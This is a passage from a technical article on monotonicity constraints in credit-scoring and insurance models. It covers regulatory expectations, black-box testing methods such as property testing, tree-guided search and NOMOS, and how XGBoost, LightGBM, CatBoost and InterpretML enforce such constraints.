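That last point comes from FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (April 2026). FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, wrote the framework with banks in a working group convened under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The framework describes practice and has no legal force, and the participating banks did not necessarily endorse every technique in it.

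FinRegLab treats monotone constraints as one option among several. Some lenders require most relationships to be linear and monotone but make exceptions for especially strong and intuitive patterns. Others allow more complexity and use tools such as Shapley values to check what the model has learned.

FinRegLab also describes relationships that change direction. People who use a moderate share of their available credit may be safer borrowers than both those who almost never use it and those who are close to their limits. If a lender forces predicted risk to rise with utilisation, its model can't assign a higher risk to people who almost never use their credit, so its predictions may get worse. If the lender doesn't impose this constraint, "credit usage too high" will be a false reason for someone whose usage was too low.

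When an input's effect changes direction, a lender can write one reason for each side of the curve and give each applicant the right one. It can also constrain the input to its dominant direction and let a related input capture the opposite effect. FinRegLab says that lenders needn't state a direction, but that any direction they state must be accurate.

A monotonicity constraint is easier to justify when a break in the trend looks accidental. In one of FinRegLab's examples, default risk falls as an input rises, except in one high range where the input has a neutral effect. A lender that finds no sensible explanation for the exception can constrain the model so that a higher value always means lower risk.

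FinRegLab also outlines a test of whether the stated reasons are right. For each reason given to a refused applicant, the lender replaces the inputs behind it with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant and runs the model again. The score should improve, and the reason should move down the list. In FinRegLab's example, four counts of late card payments contribute 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15 to an applicant's estimated risk. They would fill all four places on the notice if reported separately, so the lender groups them into a single reason that contributes 0.7, ahead of high credit utilisation at 0.2. When the lender replaces all four counts with zeros, the reason disappears and the predicted risk falls.

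This test can confirm a reason but miss a monotonicity violation. Ruth, with one missed payment, scored 640, and Colin, with two, scored 655. If each would have scored 700 with no missed payments, replacing their counts with a strong applicant's zero raises both scores, so the test confirms missed payments as a reason for both. To find that the model scores two missed payments above one, a tester has to change Ruth's count from one to two or Colin's from two to one.

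### What bank supervisors expect

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, which was the main US guidance on bank models for 15 years. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. In its own notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

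The passage most relevant to monotonicity, on "conceptual soundness", concerns whether a bank has good grounds for its model's design, including the main assumptions, the qualitative judgements and the choice of data. The agencies suggest that, for some models, measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical than an evaluation of the theory. The passage doesn't require a bank to list the directions in which inputs should move the model's output and show that the model respects them, but such evidence would fit well into the review.

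When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, the Federal Reserve recommends evaluating that judgement by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. The required directions on a bank's list are often expert judgements. A bank that requires its model to treat larger loans as riskier should therefore check whether the model underestimates or overestimates defaults on the smallest and largest loans.

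The guidance is also explicitly non-binding, and failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to traditional statistical models and to the kinds of boosted trees and neural networks that lenders use for scoring, but not to generative or agentic AI. The OCC announced that the agencies would ask for public comments on model risk, and on banks' use of AI in particular.

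An examiner may well ask why a model rewards missed payments, and a bank with a constrained model never has to answer that question. This practical advantage probably explains much of the belief that regulators accept only constrained models. A bank that can explain and justify an unconstrained model does not breach the guidance by leaving out the constraint.

### European rules

European law also relies on general standards. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation lets banks, with supervisors' approval, use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Their risk estimates, including the probability of default (PD), must be "plausible and intuitive". A PD that fell as missed payments rose would be hard to defend, but the regulation doesn't assign directions to individual inputs. The European Central Bank added machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It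 expects machine-learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

McBurnett and colleagues describe the European requirements as stricter than the American ones. They infer from the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on lending, which treat the explicability of algorithms as critical, that a lender must be able to interpret its model completely. Monotonicity alone would not make a model completely interpretable. In *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024), slides on a project in Spain's regulatory sandbox (a scheme for testing financial products under supervision), Equifax claims that monotone restrictions make a model "fully explainable". But these restrictions fix only the direction of an effect. A missed payment might lower one applicant's score by 5 points and another's by 60, and knowing that it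 cannot raise either score does not explain the difference.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used to assess individuals' creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car insurance is not on the high-risk list. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. People significantly affected by a decision can ask the user of the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could use tests for monotonicity violations as evidence of robustness, but the Act doesn't prescribe them. When it passed in 2024, the Act set the duties for these systems to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

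### Insurance rates

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. They usually require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and many require insurers to file their rating plans for review. In 2020, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, published a white paper on reviewing predictive models. The paper suggests that regulators request, among other things, an intuitive argument for why an increase in each input should raise or lower the predicted losses.

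This comes close to asking insurers to list the direction in which each factor moves the premium, but an insurer can also use its answer to justify a curve that changes direction. Very young and very old drivers both have more accidents per mile than middle-aged drivers, which explains a premium that falls with age and later rises. An insurer would need a much better explanation for a premium that fell after a second accident.

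Reviewers can look for such reversals in a table of rating factors, if the model is simple enough to have one. They can also sort policies into groups by predicted cost and check whether actual losses rise from each group to the next. If losses fall instead, the model has ranked those groups wrongly. Like AUC, this check pools many people, so it can miss a violation between two individual drivers.

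### The safe driver and the drunk driver

The best-known complaint about which drivers pay more for car insurance concerns credit history, which insurers in most states may use. A 2015 Consumer Reports investigation found that single drivers in Florida with a clean driving record and poor credit paid an average annual premium of $3,826, while those with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction paid $2,274.

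These prices don't violate individual monotonicity, though many people would call them the wrong way round. The safe driver has a better driving record but worse credit, so the two drivers are incomparable. The orderings on convictions and on credit both hold if a driver with a clean record and excellent credit pays no more than $2,274, and one with a conviction and poor credit pays at least $3,826. An insurer could therefore prove that its model had no violations on either input and still charge these prices.

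The complaint is about how the two factors rank against each other, so it calls for a pairwise ordering. Range dominance, the requirement that Gupta and colleagues found easier to apply, expresses it well. For a driver who starts with a clean record and excellent credit and pays P, getting a drunk-driving conviction should raise the premium by at least as much as dropping to poor credit:

2,274 − P ≥ 3,826 − P.

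P cancels out, and the inequality fails by $1,552 whatever its value.

Whether an insurer should satisfy it depends on the reason for the ordering. Insurers argue that credit history predicts claims. If poor credit is associated with higher losses than one conviction, a ranking based on risk alone would support the Florida prices. Critics usually object on ethical grounds, arguing that a car-insurance premium should depend mainly on how people drive.

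California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires car insurers to base premiums on three factors in decreasing order of importance: the driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. Insurers can use other factors only with the insurance commissioner's approval, and those factors must carry less weight than the first three. Credit history is not an approved factor. The state enforces the ranking through weights that reflect each factor's average effect across an insurer's drivers, so the ranking applies to the rating plan as a whole. A driver with a worse record can still pay less than one with a better record who drives much further.

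## Finding violations by testing a model from outside

A bank or regulator with a list of orderings still has to check whether a model satisfies them. The model may belong to a vendor that won't reveal how it works, or it may be too complicated to read. A black-box test can be used in either case because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test is to take a real application, make one ordered input worse and run the model on both versions. If missed payments range from 0 to 10, a tester can run all 11 versions of an application and compare each with the next. If adding one missed payment never improves the result, adding several can't either, so the 11 runs show whether the model treats missed payments consistently for that applicant, but not for anyone else.

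Ten ordered inputs with 11 values each would give about 26 billion versions of every application, so the tester has to sample. The results then depend on how the tester draws the pairs, as two faulty models show. One is Sharma and Wehrheim's loan tree. For incomes from $30,000 to just under $50,000, it cuts the loan from high to medium when the contract length reaches 10. The other is the model that scored Ruth and Colin. Suppose its score falls with every missed payment except the second, which raises it from 640 to 655.

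| Faulty model | Violations among single steps | Violations among random pairs of values |
|---|---|---|
| Loan tree, contract length | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| Ruth and Colin's bank, missed payments | 10% | 1.8% |

(The figures for the tree assume incomes spread evenly from 0 to $100,000 and contract lengths spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 20.)

The tree's output is too high for everyone on one side of a threshold, so long steps often cross the threshold but single steps rarely do. The fault in the bank's model is a small bump that shows up only when neighbouring values are compared. A sensible test therefore mixes short and long steps.

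### What a clean result shows

A tester who draws N independent pairs and finds no violation can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/N. This is because, if a share p of the pairs the tester might draw are violations, the chance of missing them all is (1 − p)^N, which is about 5% when p = 3/N. The limit is 0.3% for 1,000 pairs and 0.06% for 5,000. The tester needs about 300,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one pair in 100,000.

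N is the number of independent draws. Testing eleven versions of each of 1,000 applications gives 10,000 comparisons, but N is still 1,000 because they come from only 1,000 applicants. If the test finds no violations, the tester can conclude that fewer than about 0.3% of applicants have a violation on that input, not the 0.03% that an N of 10,000 would give.

The limit also holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. If the test used last year's applicants, the limit may not hold at a new branch with different customers. Results from random combinations of inputs are weak evidence about real applicants, who make up only a small share of the possible combinations.

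A model with a low average rate of violations can still have a serious fault. If the violations all fall on one group that makes up 0.05% of applicants, a random sample of 1,000 will more likely than not contain nobody from that group. A low average rate also doesn't protect a lender from people who look for violations on purpose. A broker who can submit the same application many times with small changes needs to find only one change that helps.

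### Distance from monotonicity

The violation rate depends on the choice of pairs, so theorists often measure a model's distance from monotonicity instead. This is the smallest share of its outputs, over all possible inputs, that would have to change to remove every violation. At Ruth and Colin's bank, raising the score for one missed payment from 640 to 655 would remove them all. That changes one of the 11 scores for an applicant like them, a distance of about 9%.

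Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how few queries are needed to distinguish an object that has some property from one that is far from having it. Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues studied a method now called the edge tester in *Testing Monotonicity* (2000). It applies to a model with n ordered yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. The tester picks a random case, flips one random input and compares the model's answers before and after the flip. If each possible case is a corner of an n-dimensional cube, the two cases being compared are joined by an edge.

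If the distance is at least ε, at least a share ε/n of the edges are violations. The proof repairs the model one input at a time, swapping the two answers wherever flipping that input produces a violation. Swapping never increases the number of violations along the other inputs, so none are left after n rounds. Each violated edge accounts for at most two changed answers. A model that needs at least ε × 2^n changes must therefore start with at least ε × 2^(n−1) violated edges, out of n × 2^(n−1) in total.

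For example, a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible cases. If its distance from monotonicity is at least 1%, at least 0.05% of its edges are violations. By the 3/N rule, testing 6,000 random edges, which takes 12,000 queries, has a 95% chance of finding one. If the test finds none, the model is probably within 1% of a monotone one, but it may still have violations.

Credit models produce scores and use inputs with many values. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2013), in *Optimal Bounds for Monotonicity and Lipschitz Testing over Hypercubes and Hypergrids*, showed that a number of queries proportional to n/ε is also enough for scores if the inputs are yes-or-no. With k values per input, comparing only adjacent values no longer works well. A model that approves everyone in the lower half of an input's range and nobody in the upper half is as far from monotone as a yes-or-no model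 can be, but only one of the k − 1 steps between adjacent values is a violation. Their tester therefore compares values that are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on apart, and needs a number of queries proportional to n log k/ε. They also proved that no tester can improve on this by more than a constant factor when the output can take any number of values.

For yes-or-no decisions, Khot, Minzer and Safra (2015) gave a faster tester in *On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric-type Theorems*. It needs about √n/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Boolean Function Monotonicity Testing Requires (Almost) n^1/2 Queries* (2025) proved that no tester can do much better as n grows, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. The faster tester is little help to a bank, because at ε = 1%, √n/ε² is smaller than n/ε only when the model has more than 10,000 inputs.

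The distance also gives every possible case the same weight, including people who could not exist. A model can therefore be very close to monotone by this measure and still misorder many real applicants, if its few faults are concentrated in cases like theirs.

### Searching with an imitation of the model

Random tests don't learn from the model's answers. Sharma and Wehrheim devised a search that does, using a decision tree as a stand-in for the model:

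1. Run the model on a set of inputs (90% random and 10% from the training data) and record its answers.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those answers.
3. Translate the tree into logical conditions, and have a solver look for two cases that satisfy the conditions and violate the ordering.
4. Run the real model on the two cases. If its answers are also in the wrong order, the search has found a violation.
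5. If not, add the two cases and the model's real answers to the data, retrain the tree and try again.

Their loan tree shows how the third step works. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, such as "if the contract is shorter than 10 and the income is at least 30, the loan is high". The solver, Z3, gets a copy of the rules for each of two applicants, along with three conditions: the first applicant's contract is no longer than the second's, their incomes are equal, and the first gets a larger loan. Z3 returns the violation already described, with an income of 30 for both applicants and contract lengths of 9 and 10. The tree ignores the number of children, so the tester can choose any number that is the same for both applicants.

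Retraining is slow, so the search collects many candidate pairs before each round. It can do this by forbidding the values that Z3 has just returned. If the first contract can't be 9, Z3 returns 8, then 7 and so on. These pairs are similar and cover little of the tree. The search can also reverse one of the conditions on a case's path through the tree, which sends the solver to a different branch. This finds nothing new in the loan tree, because every violation is between the same two branches, but a larger tree may have faults in many places.

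If Z3 finds no pair, the tree is monotone, but the model may not be, so the search ends without a result. Every violation it reports is real, because it checks each pair on the model itself before reporting it.

Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine types of model on ten public data sets and searched all 90 models for violations in three ways, with a limit of about 1,000 pairs each. Property-based testing used a standard software-testing tool that generates inputs and checks a stated rule. Adaptive random testing drew random pairs, with a bias towards those unlike the pairs already tried. Two pairs counted as unlike if their midpoints were far apart or one pair spanned a much larger gap than the other. The table shows in how many models each method found a violation.

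| Type of model | Tree-guided search | Adaptive random | Property-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (10 models) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Neural network (10) | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Boosted trees, unconstrained (10) | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Boosted trees, constrained (10) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine types (90) | 68 | 58 | 42 |

The tree-guided search was also the fastest on every model. But it found no violation in nine models where another method found one. All nine came from two data sets on which the models were inaccurate, and the trees apparently approximated them poorly. Counting these nine, at least 77 of the 90 models had a violation, including at least 75 of the 80 trained without constraints.

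That number is less alarming than it looks, because Sharma and Wehrheim chose the orderings from earlier work and their own assumptions. In census data, for example, they required that growing older never turn a prediction of high income into one of low income, although many people earn less after they retire. Some of the violations may therefore show a fault in the list of orderings rather than in the model. The high count for logistic regression also suggests this. When such a model gives a yes-or-no answer, each input has a single weight, so a violation means that the weight has the opposite sign to the one expected, which anyone who can see the weights can find without a search.

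The same team later built a tool that also tests other properties, such as fairness (*MLCheck*; Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021). When the tester can see inside the model, a solver can sometimes analyze the model itself and prove that it has no violations.

### Violations in constrained models

The most surprising result is that two constrained models had violations. Sharma and Wehrheim trained both on data about cars using LightGBM, a library for boosted trees that can restrict the trees so that stated orderings hold. The violations were rare, and the search had to retrain its imitation tree an average of 35 times for one model and 18 for the other before it found a violation.

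Sharma and Wehrheim don't explain the failures. One possible cause is that the models chose among several classes. In *Monotonicity constraints in the multinomial case*, a discussion on the user forum of XGBoost, a similar library, one reply says that the constraint applies to the score each tree produces. A model with several classes has a separate score for each class and picks the highest, so the choice can be in the wrong order even if every score obeys the constraint. Suppose a higher income changes the scores like this (the numbers are invented):

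| | No loan | Medium loan | High loan | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | high |
| Higher income | 0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | medium |

The applicant with the higher income gets the smaller loan, even though no score fell. This can't happen with a single score and a fixed cutoff, which is how most lenders use boosted trees. The same effect may explain the two car models, but that remains a guess, and an error in the library could also explain them.

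It is also unclear whether later versions of LightGBM would pass. Contributors reworked its constraint code in 2019 and 2020, but for a different reason. CharlesAuguste (2019), who proposed the change in *Less restrictive monotone constraints*, complained that the library enforced orderings too strictly, making models less accurate. A lender that relies on a constraint should therefore test the finished model with the same software version and final decision rule it uses in production.

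### Writing an ordering as a test

Different orderings need different test programs, which are tedious to write and easy to get wrong. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) introduces NOMOS, a language in which a user states the rule and software generates the test. A "k-safety property" takes k runs of the model to check. For example, checking the rule "a person with no income gets no loan" takes one run, and checking individual monotonicity takes two.

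The first example requires that models trained on the COMPAS data about defendants never predict a lower risk of reoffending because a defendant has more felonies. The NOMOS version has three parts. The first adds a random number from 1 to 10 to a defendant's felony count, changes nothing else, and rejects the new case if the total exceeds 20. The second runs the model on the original and new cases, and the model returns 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high risk. The third requires that the original case's score not exceed the new one's. The software draws defendants from the test data, applies these steps and saves each distinct pair that breaks the rule.

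Christakis and colleagues trained a small neural network and a decision tree on each of two datasets, COMPAS and German credit. None of these four models produces the commercial COMPAS score. They ran 5,000 tests for each property and repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds. The table shows the average number of distinct violations per 5,000 tests.

| Input | Network, input raised | Network, input lowered | Tree, input raised | Tree, input lowered |
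|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: felonies | 42.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| COMPAS: misdemeanours | 619.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| COMPAS: prior offences | 0.5 | 0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| COMPAS: other offences | 289.0 | 3.0 | 91.1 | 8.0 |
| German: loan amount | 0 | 0 | 122.3 | 75.4 |
| German: credit history (higher is worse) | 78.1 | 122.8 | 8.0 | 31.2 |
| German: years of employment | 13.5 | 30.9 | 9.1 | 40.9 |
| German: instalments as a share of income | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
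| German: job level | 47.9 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising and lowering an input test the same ordering, yet the network had about 620 violations when the number of misdemeanours was raised and 4 when it was lowered. The difference must come from which records the tests compare. Most defendants presumably have few misdemeanours or none, so lowering the count produces few distinct pairs, all close to real records. Raising it produces long records that were rare or absent in the training data. The violations are real, but how much they matter depends on whether defendants with such records ever come before the court.

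A model can also have no violations because it almost always ignores the input. Six of the 22 properties tested on these data had no violations in either model, but in four of those six, the input almost never affected the answer. A tester should therefore also record how often the output moved in the right direction. If it hardly ever moved, the absence of violations is little evidence of how the model treats that input.

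Higher accuracy did not mean fewer violations. On the COMPAS data, the network was slightly more accurate than the tree (74% against 72%) but had over three times as many violations across all 12 properties (960 against 295).

Thousands of tests can be expensive if the tester pays for each run of the model. In 2025, Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis presented a faster version of NOMOS in *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*. The new version skips any run that can't change the result of a test. For example, if the original defendant is rated low risk, adding felonies can't produce a lower rating, so the software doesn't run the second case. It also tries different orders for the runs and keeps the fastest. It found the same number of violations as before and raised the number of tests per second by a median of 33%. It skipped 27% of the runs on the COMPAS data and 34% on the German data.

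The saving in model runs depends on the model having few possible answers. If it returns a credit score from 300 to 850, the first score is rarely 300, so the second could be lower and the tester nearly always has to run both.

### Models that give random answers

A misordered pair proves a violation in the models discussed so far because they always give the same answer to the same input. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may grant the same defendant bail on one run and refuse it on the next. Suppose it grants bail half the time both to a defendant with one conviction and to an otherwise identical defendant with two. If the tester asks once about each, there is a 25% chance that only the defendant with two convictions gets bail, even though the model treats them the same.

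The ordering then has to apply to probabilities, so another conviction must not raise the chance of bail. Checking this takes many runs. If the true chances of bail are 40% with one conviction and 60% with two, about 75 answers for each defendant give an 80% chance of detecting the violation, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the chances are 50% and 55%, it takes about 1,200 answers each. A tester who checks 1,000 pairs this way could get around 50 false alarms from a model with no violations, so they should test every flagged pair again with fresh answers.

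Christakis and colleagues faced a similar problem with a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. They required that it succeed at least as often when it starts higher above the ground, which gives it more time. Chance affects each landing, so they ran the program ten times from each height and compared the number of successes. Ten independent runs from each height would have been too few, because if the program succeeded half the time from both, the higher start would have fewer successes in about 41% of tests by luck alone. They therefore used the same ten random seeds for both heights, so that the program faced the same chance events from each.

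Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, distinguishes a "seed-bug", a failure tied to one random seed, from a bug in which the program fails more often than the best possible program would. The distinction also matters in lending and bail, where one bad random outcome harms the person who gets it, but a tester must find a difference in probabilities to show that the model violates the ordering.

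Sharing seeds helps less with a language model, which writes its answer piece by piece. The probabilities for each piece depend on everything before it, so one changed fact in the question can alter every later choice. Some providers offer a setting that always picks the most probable next piece, which removes most of the randomness, but the results apply only to that setting. If the provider reveals the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the tester can compare those directly. This works best when the model answers immediately, because a model that writes out its reasoning first can reach different probabilities each time.

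### Edits that change more than one fact

A second problem is that a single fact is harder to change on its own in text than in a table. A tester can change the number of convictions in a table and nothing else, but in a written case file, changing "one conviction" to "two convictions" may contradict a later sentence that calls the defendant a first offender. Correcting that sentence changes more of the wording, and adding details of the new conviction makes the file longer. If the model's answer then moves in the wrong direction, any of these changes could be the cause.

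Christakis and colleagues, for example, tested a model that classified hotel reviews as positive or negative. The reviews had separate sections for what guests liked and disliked. They added the complaints from one review to the complaints in another and required that the result not become more positive. The model broke this rule in about 795 distinct cases per 5,000 tests. Some of these may not be errors, because a guest might write "nothing, we loved it" in the space for complaints, and adding that to another review could reasonably make it more positive.

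A tester can avoid some of these problems by generating each case file from a table with a fixed template, so that only the number changes. But real files don't read like templates, and a model may treat them differently. With real files, the tester can measure the effect of wording by also rewording them without changing the facts, such as by replacing "was convicted of" with "has a conviction for". If rewording makes the model more lenient in 6% of files and an extra conviction does so in 7%, most of the apparent violations probably come from the wording.

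## Keeping boosted trees and scorecards in order

A lender that builds its own model can prevent monotonicity violations instead of searching for them afterwards. For boosted trees, this takes one extra setting in the training software. The idea is easiest to see in a points scorecard, where a lender can put the points for an input in order by hand.

### Merging bands in a scorecard

A scorecard usually divides a numeric input into bands, each with its own points. If the points for two neighbouring bands are in the wrong order, the usual repair is to merge the bands so that they share one value.

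Here are invented figures for 10,000 borrowers:

| Missed payments | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate | After first merger | After second merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 240 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| One | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Two | 600 | 54 | 9.0% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Three or more | 400 | 24 | 6.0% | 7.8% | 7.9% |

The default rate falls from 9% to 6% between the last two bands, so the lender merges them. The merged band has 78 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, or 7.8%. That is below the 8% for borrowers with one missed payment, so the lender must merge that band too, which gives all three a rate of 7.9%.

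Statisticians call this procedure pooling adjacent violators. Among all sets of rates that respect the ordering, it finds the one with the smallest value of

Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is a band's original rate, ŷᵢ its new rate and wᵢ its number of borrowers. scikit-learn's *Isotonic regression*, a manual page for a widely used Python library, gives the same formula for its own pooling tool.

Pooling removes the monotonicity violation, but it also makes the scorecard treat six missed payments the same as one. The drop from 9% to 6% is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it may be chance or it may be real, and pooling gives the same result either way.

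A scorecard's points can be out of order even when the default rates across an input's bands are in order, because lenders calculate the rates for one input at a time but usually fit the points for all inputs together. If each band has its own weight, correlation with another input, such as recent credit inquiries, can put the points in the wrong order. A common alternative is to replace each band with its log-odds of default and fit a single weight for the whole input. The points then follow the order of the default rates, provided the weight has the expected sign.

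### Why a tree needs more than a check at each split

The software that trains a decision tree sets the bands itself. At each step, it tries many possible splits, estimates a value for each side and keeps the split that most improves the fit. If a monotone constraint requires risk to rise with an input, the software also rejects any split that gives the lower estimate to the side with the higher input values. XGBoost does this in the source file *split_evaluator.h* by setting the split's gain to minus infinity, so that any other option beats it.

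This check is not enough. Suppose a tree estimates the PD, which must never fall as missed payments rise but may move either way with the age of the account. The first split separates borrowers with at most one missed payment, 4% of whom default, from those with two or more, 10% of whom default. These rates are in the right order. The software then splits the first group by age of account. A fifth of this group have accounts less than two years old, and 12% of them default, compared with 2% of the rest. Because this split doesn't use missed payments, the check doesn't apply. A borrower with a new account now gets a PD of 12% with one missed payment but only 10% with two.

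XGBoost prevents this by using the midpoint of the first two values, 7%, as a bound. Every leaf that later grows on the low side of the split must have a value of at most 7%, and every leaf on the high side must have a value of at least 7%.

| Missed payments | Age of account | PD with the check alone | PD with the check and the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | under 2 years | 12% | 7% |
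| None or one | 2 years or more | 2% | 2% |
| Two or more | any | 10% | 10% |

Later splits inherit the bound, and further splits on missed payments add tighter ones. XGBoost applies the bounds before it calculates a split's gain, so the split by age of account looks less useful once its 12% has become 7%. (The percentages keep the arithmetic simple. In a boosted model of default, the trees' values are usually small additions to the log-odds.)

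The bounds guarantee the ordering for the whole tree. Two borrowers who differ only in missed payments follow the same path until a split on missed payments separates them, if one ever does. After that split, the borrower with fewer missed payments can't get a value above the midpoint, and the other can't get one below it.

The guarantee also holds for a sum of trees. Suppose Colin has missed two payments and Ruth has missed one. If every tree gives Colin at least as high a risk as Ruth, his total is at least as high as hers. Converting the totals into probabilities keeps this order because the S-shaped curve used for the conversion always rises.

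Requiring every tree to be monotone is stricter than necessary, since a total can rise even if a few of its parts fall. It also prevents later trees from correcting some mistakes. If the early trees make the second missed payment count for too much, later trees can keep or widen the gap between Ruth and Colin, but they can't narrow it. Boosting software limits these mistakes by multiplying each tree's values by a small number, the learning rate, so that no single tree adds much.

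### Looser bounds

The midpoint often restricts a tree more than the ordering requires. In the example, it cut 12% to 7%, although 10% would have been low enough. In *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) proposed two looser methods for LightGBM, which then used the midpoint.

They illustrate the methods with one ordered input and one free input. The first split, on the ordered input, gives 0.3 on the low side and 0.6 on the high side. The second split uses the free input to divide the high side into groups with values of 0.5 and 0.8. The low side contains a group whose true value is 0.7 and whose free input matches the 0.8 group's.

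| LightGBM's name for the method | Upper bound on the group | Value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | midpoint of the first split | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Intermediate | lowest value anywhere on the high side | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advanced | lowest value on the high side among cases with a matching free input | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Only the advanced method reaches the true value. The looser methods need more bookkeeping because a new split on one side of the tree can change the bounds on the other. Auguste and colleagues found that the intermediate method took about as long as the midpoint method, while the advanced method could take up to twice as long in extreme cases.

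They also multiply the gain of any split on an ordered input by a factor that increases with depth. This discourages such splits near the top of the tree, where they put bounds on everything below them and the software can't calculate in advance how much those bounds will worsen the fit. At a setting of 2, the factor is 0 on the first two levels, 0.5 on the third and 0.75 on the fourth.

In a test on census records of 48,842 people, the models predicted who earned more than $50,000, with monotonicity constraints on age, education and weekly working hours. Compared with the midpoint, the best combination of these changes reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% when the models performed best. The choice of bounds seems to matter much less with many trees than with a single tree.

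LightGBM now offers both methods and the penalty on early splits, but it defaults to the basic method, which its documentation describes as over-constraining. A lender that turns on the constraint and changes nothing else therefore gets the most restrictive version.

### Differences between the libraries

The boosted-tree libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost all use the same codes to constrain an input. A 1 means the output must never fall as the input rises, −1 means the output must never rise as the input rises, and 0 means no constraint. The libraries differ in how they enforce these constraints and in what can go wrong.

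XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* warns that constrained trees may be needlessly shallow with two of its training methods. These methods group an input's values into bins and consider splits only between bins, so the constraint may rule out every candidate split. Allowing more bins reduces the problem. Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost has also supported constraints in trees that predict several outcomes. If the two sides of a split are in the wrong order for one outcome, both get the same value for that outcome, much like merged bands in a scorecard. The constraint applies to each outcome separately, so the final choice among several classes can still be in the wrong order.

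LightGBM can fit a linear formula in each leaf (an end point of a tree) instead of a single value. It applies monotonicity constraints when it chooses the splits but not when it fits the formulas, so a formula may slope the wrong way. A lender that uses both options therefore has no guarantee that the model is monotonic.

The CatBoost documentation says the result will be monotone but doesn't explain the method. According to Koklev, the library uses symmetric trees, which apply the same split at every node on a level, and adjusts the leaf values in each round to keep the whole model monotone. CatBoost supports these constraints on CPUs but not GPUs.

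CatBoost also treats a missing value as lower than any other unless the user changes the setting. If predicted risk must never fall as missed payments rise, an applicant with no recorded count gets a predicted risk no higher than that of an otherwise identical applicant with zero missed payments. Applicants could therefore benefit from leaving the field blank.

### Additive models with monotone curves

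Pooling works on the curves of an additive model much as it does on the bands of a scorecard. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), part of the software package InterpretML, builds each curve from many small trees that use only one input. Users can constrain the curves during training or pool them afterwards. They can also edit them by hand, as clinicians have done with medical models.

The developers recommend pooling afterwards in InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, because a constrained model may use a correlated input to get around the constraint. Garve, in *Monotone models*, had asked them for constraints during training, and one reply described an extreme case, in which the data contain two copies of an input and the user constrains only one. Suppose the data suggest that one missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default and two add only 0.5. The model could then learn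 these curves (the numbers are invented):

| | No missed payments | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained copy | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Free copy | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Total | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The constrained curve looks right, but the total still falls at the second missed payment. Exact copies are easy to remove, but credit files also contain near copies, such as missed payments over the past 12 months and over the past 24. Constrained boosted trees can have the same problem, which is harder to see because they have no separate curves to inspect.

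Pooling one curve after training doesn't solve this either, since part of the dip may remain in the other. But the user can see both dips and pool both curves. Garve objected that changing a curve after training alters what the model has learned, and another user expected constraints during training to give better accuracy. The developers now support both methods. One of them agreed that a lender that needs an ordering on every input should impose it during training.

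Terms that take two inputs cause another problem. Suppose a second missed payment adds 0.3 on its own curve, but a joint term with age of account subtracts 0.5 for new accounts. The second missed payment then lowers those borrowers' risk score by 0.2. InterpretML's pooling tool changes only the single-input curves, so the developers advise leaving out any joint term that includes an input that must stay monotonic.

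Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023), in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, found a way to keep the joint terms:

1. Choose the pairs of inputs whose joint effects matter most.
2. Train a constrained XGBoost model that can combine only those pairs.
3. Add up the leaves that use the same input or pair, which gives a set of curves and joint terms.
4. Move any part of a joint term that depends on one input alone into that input's curve.

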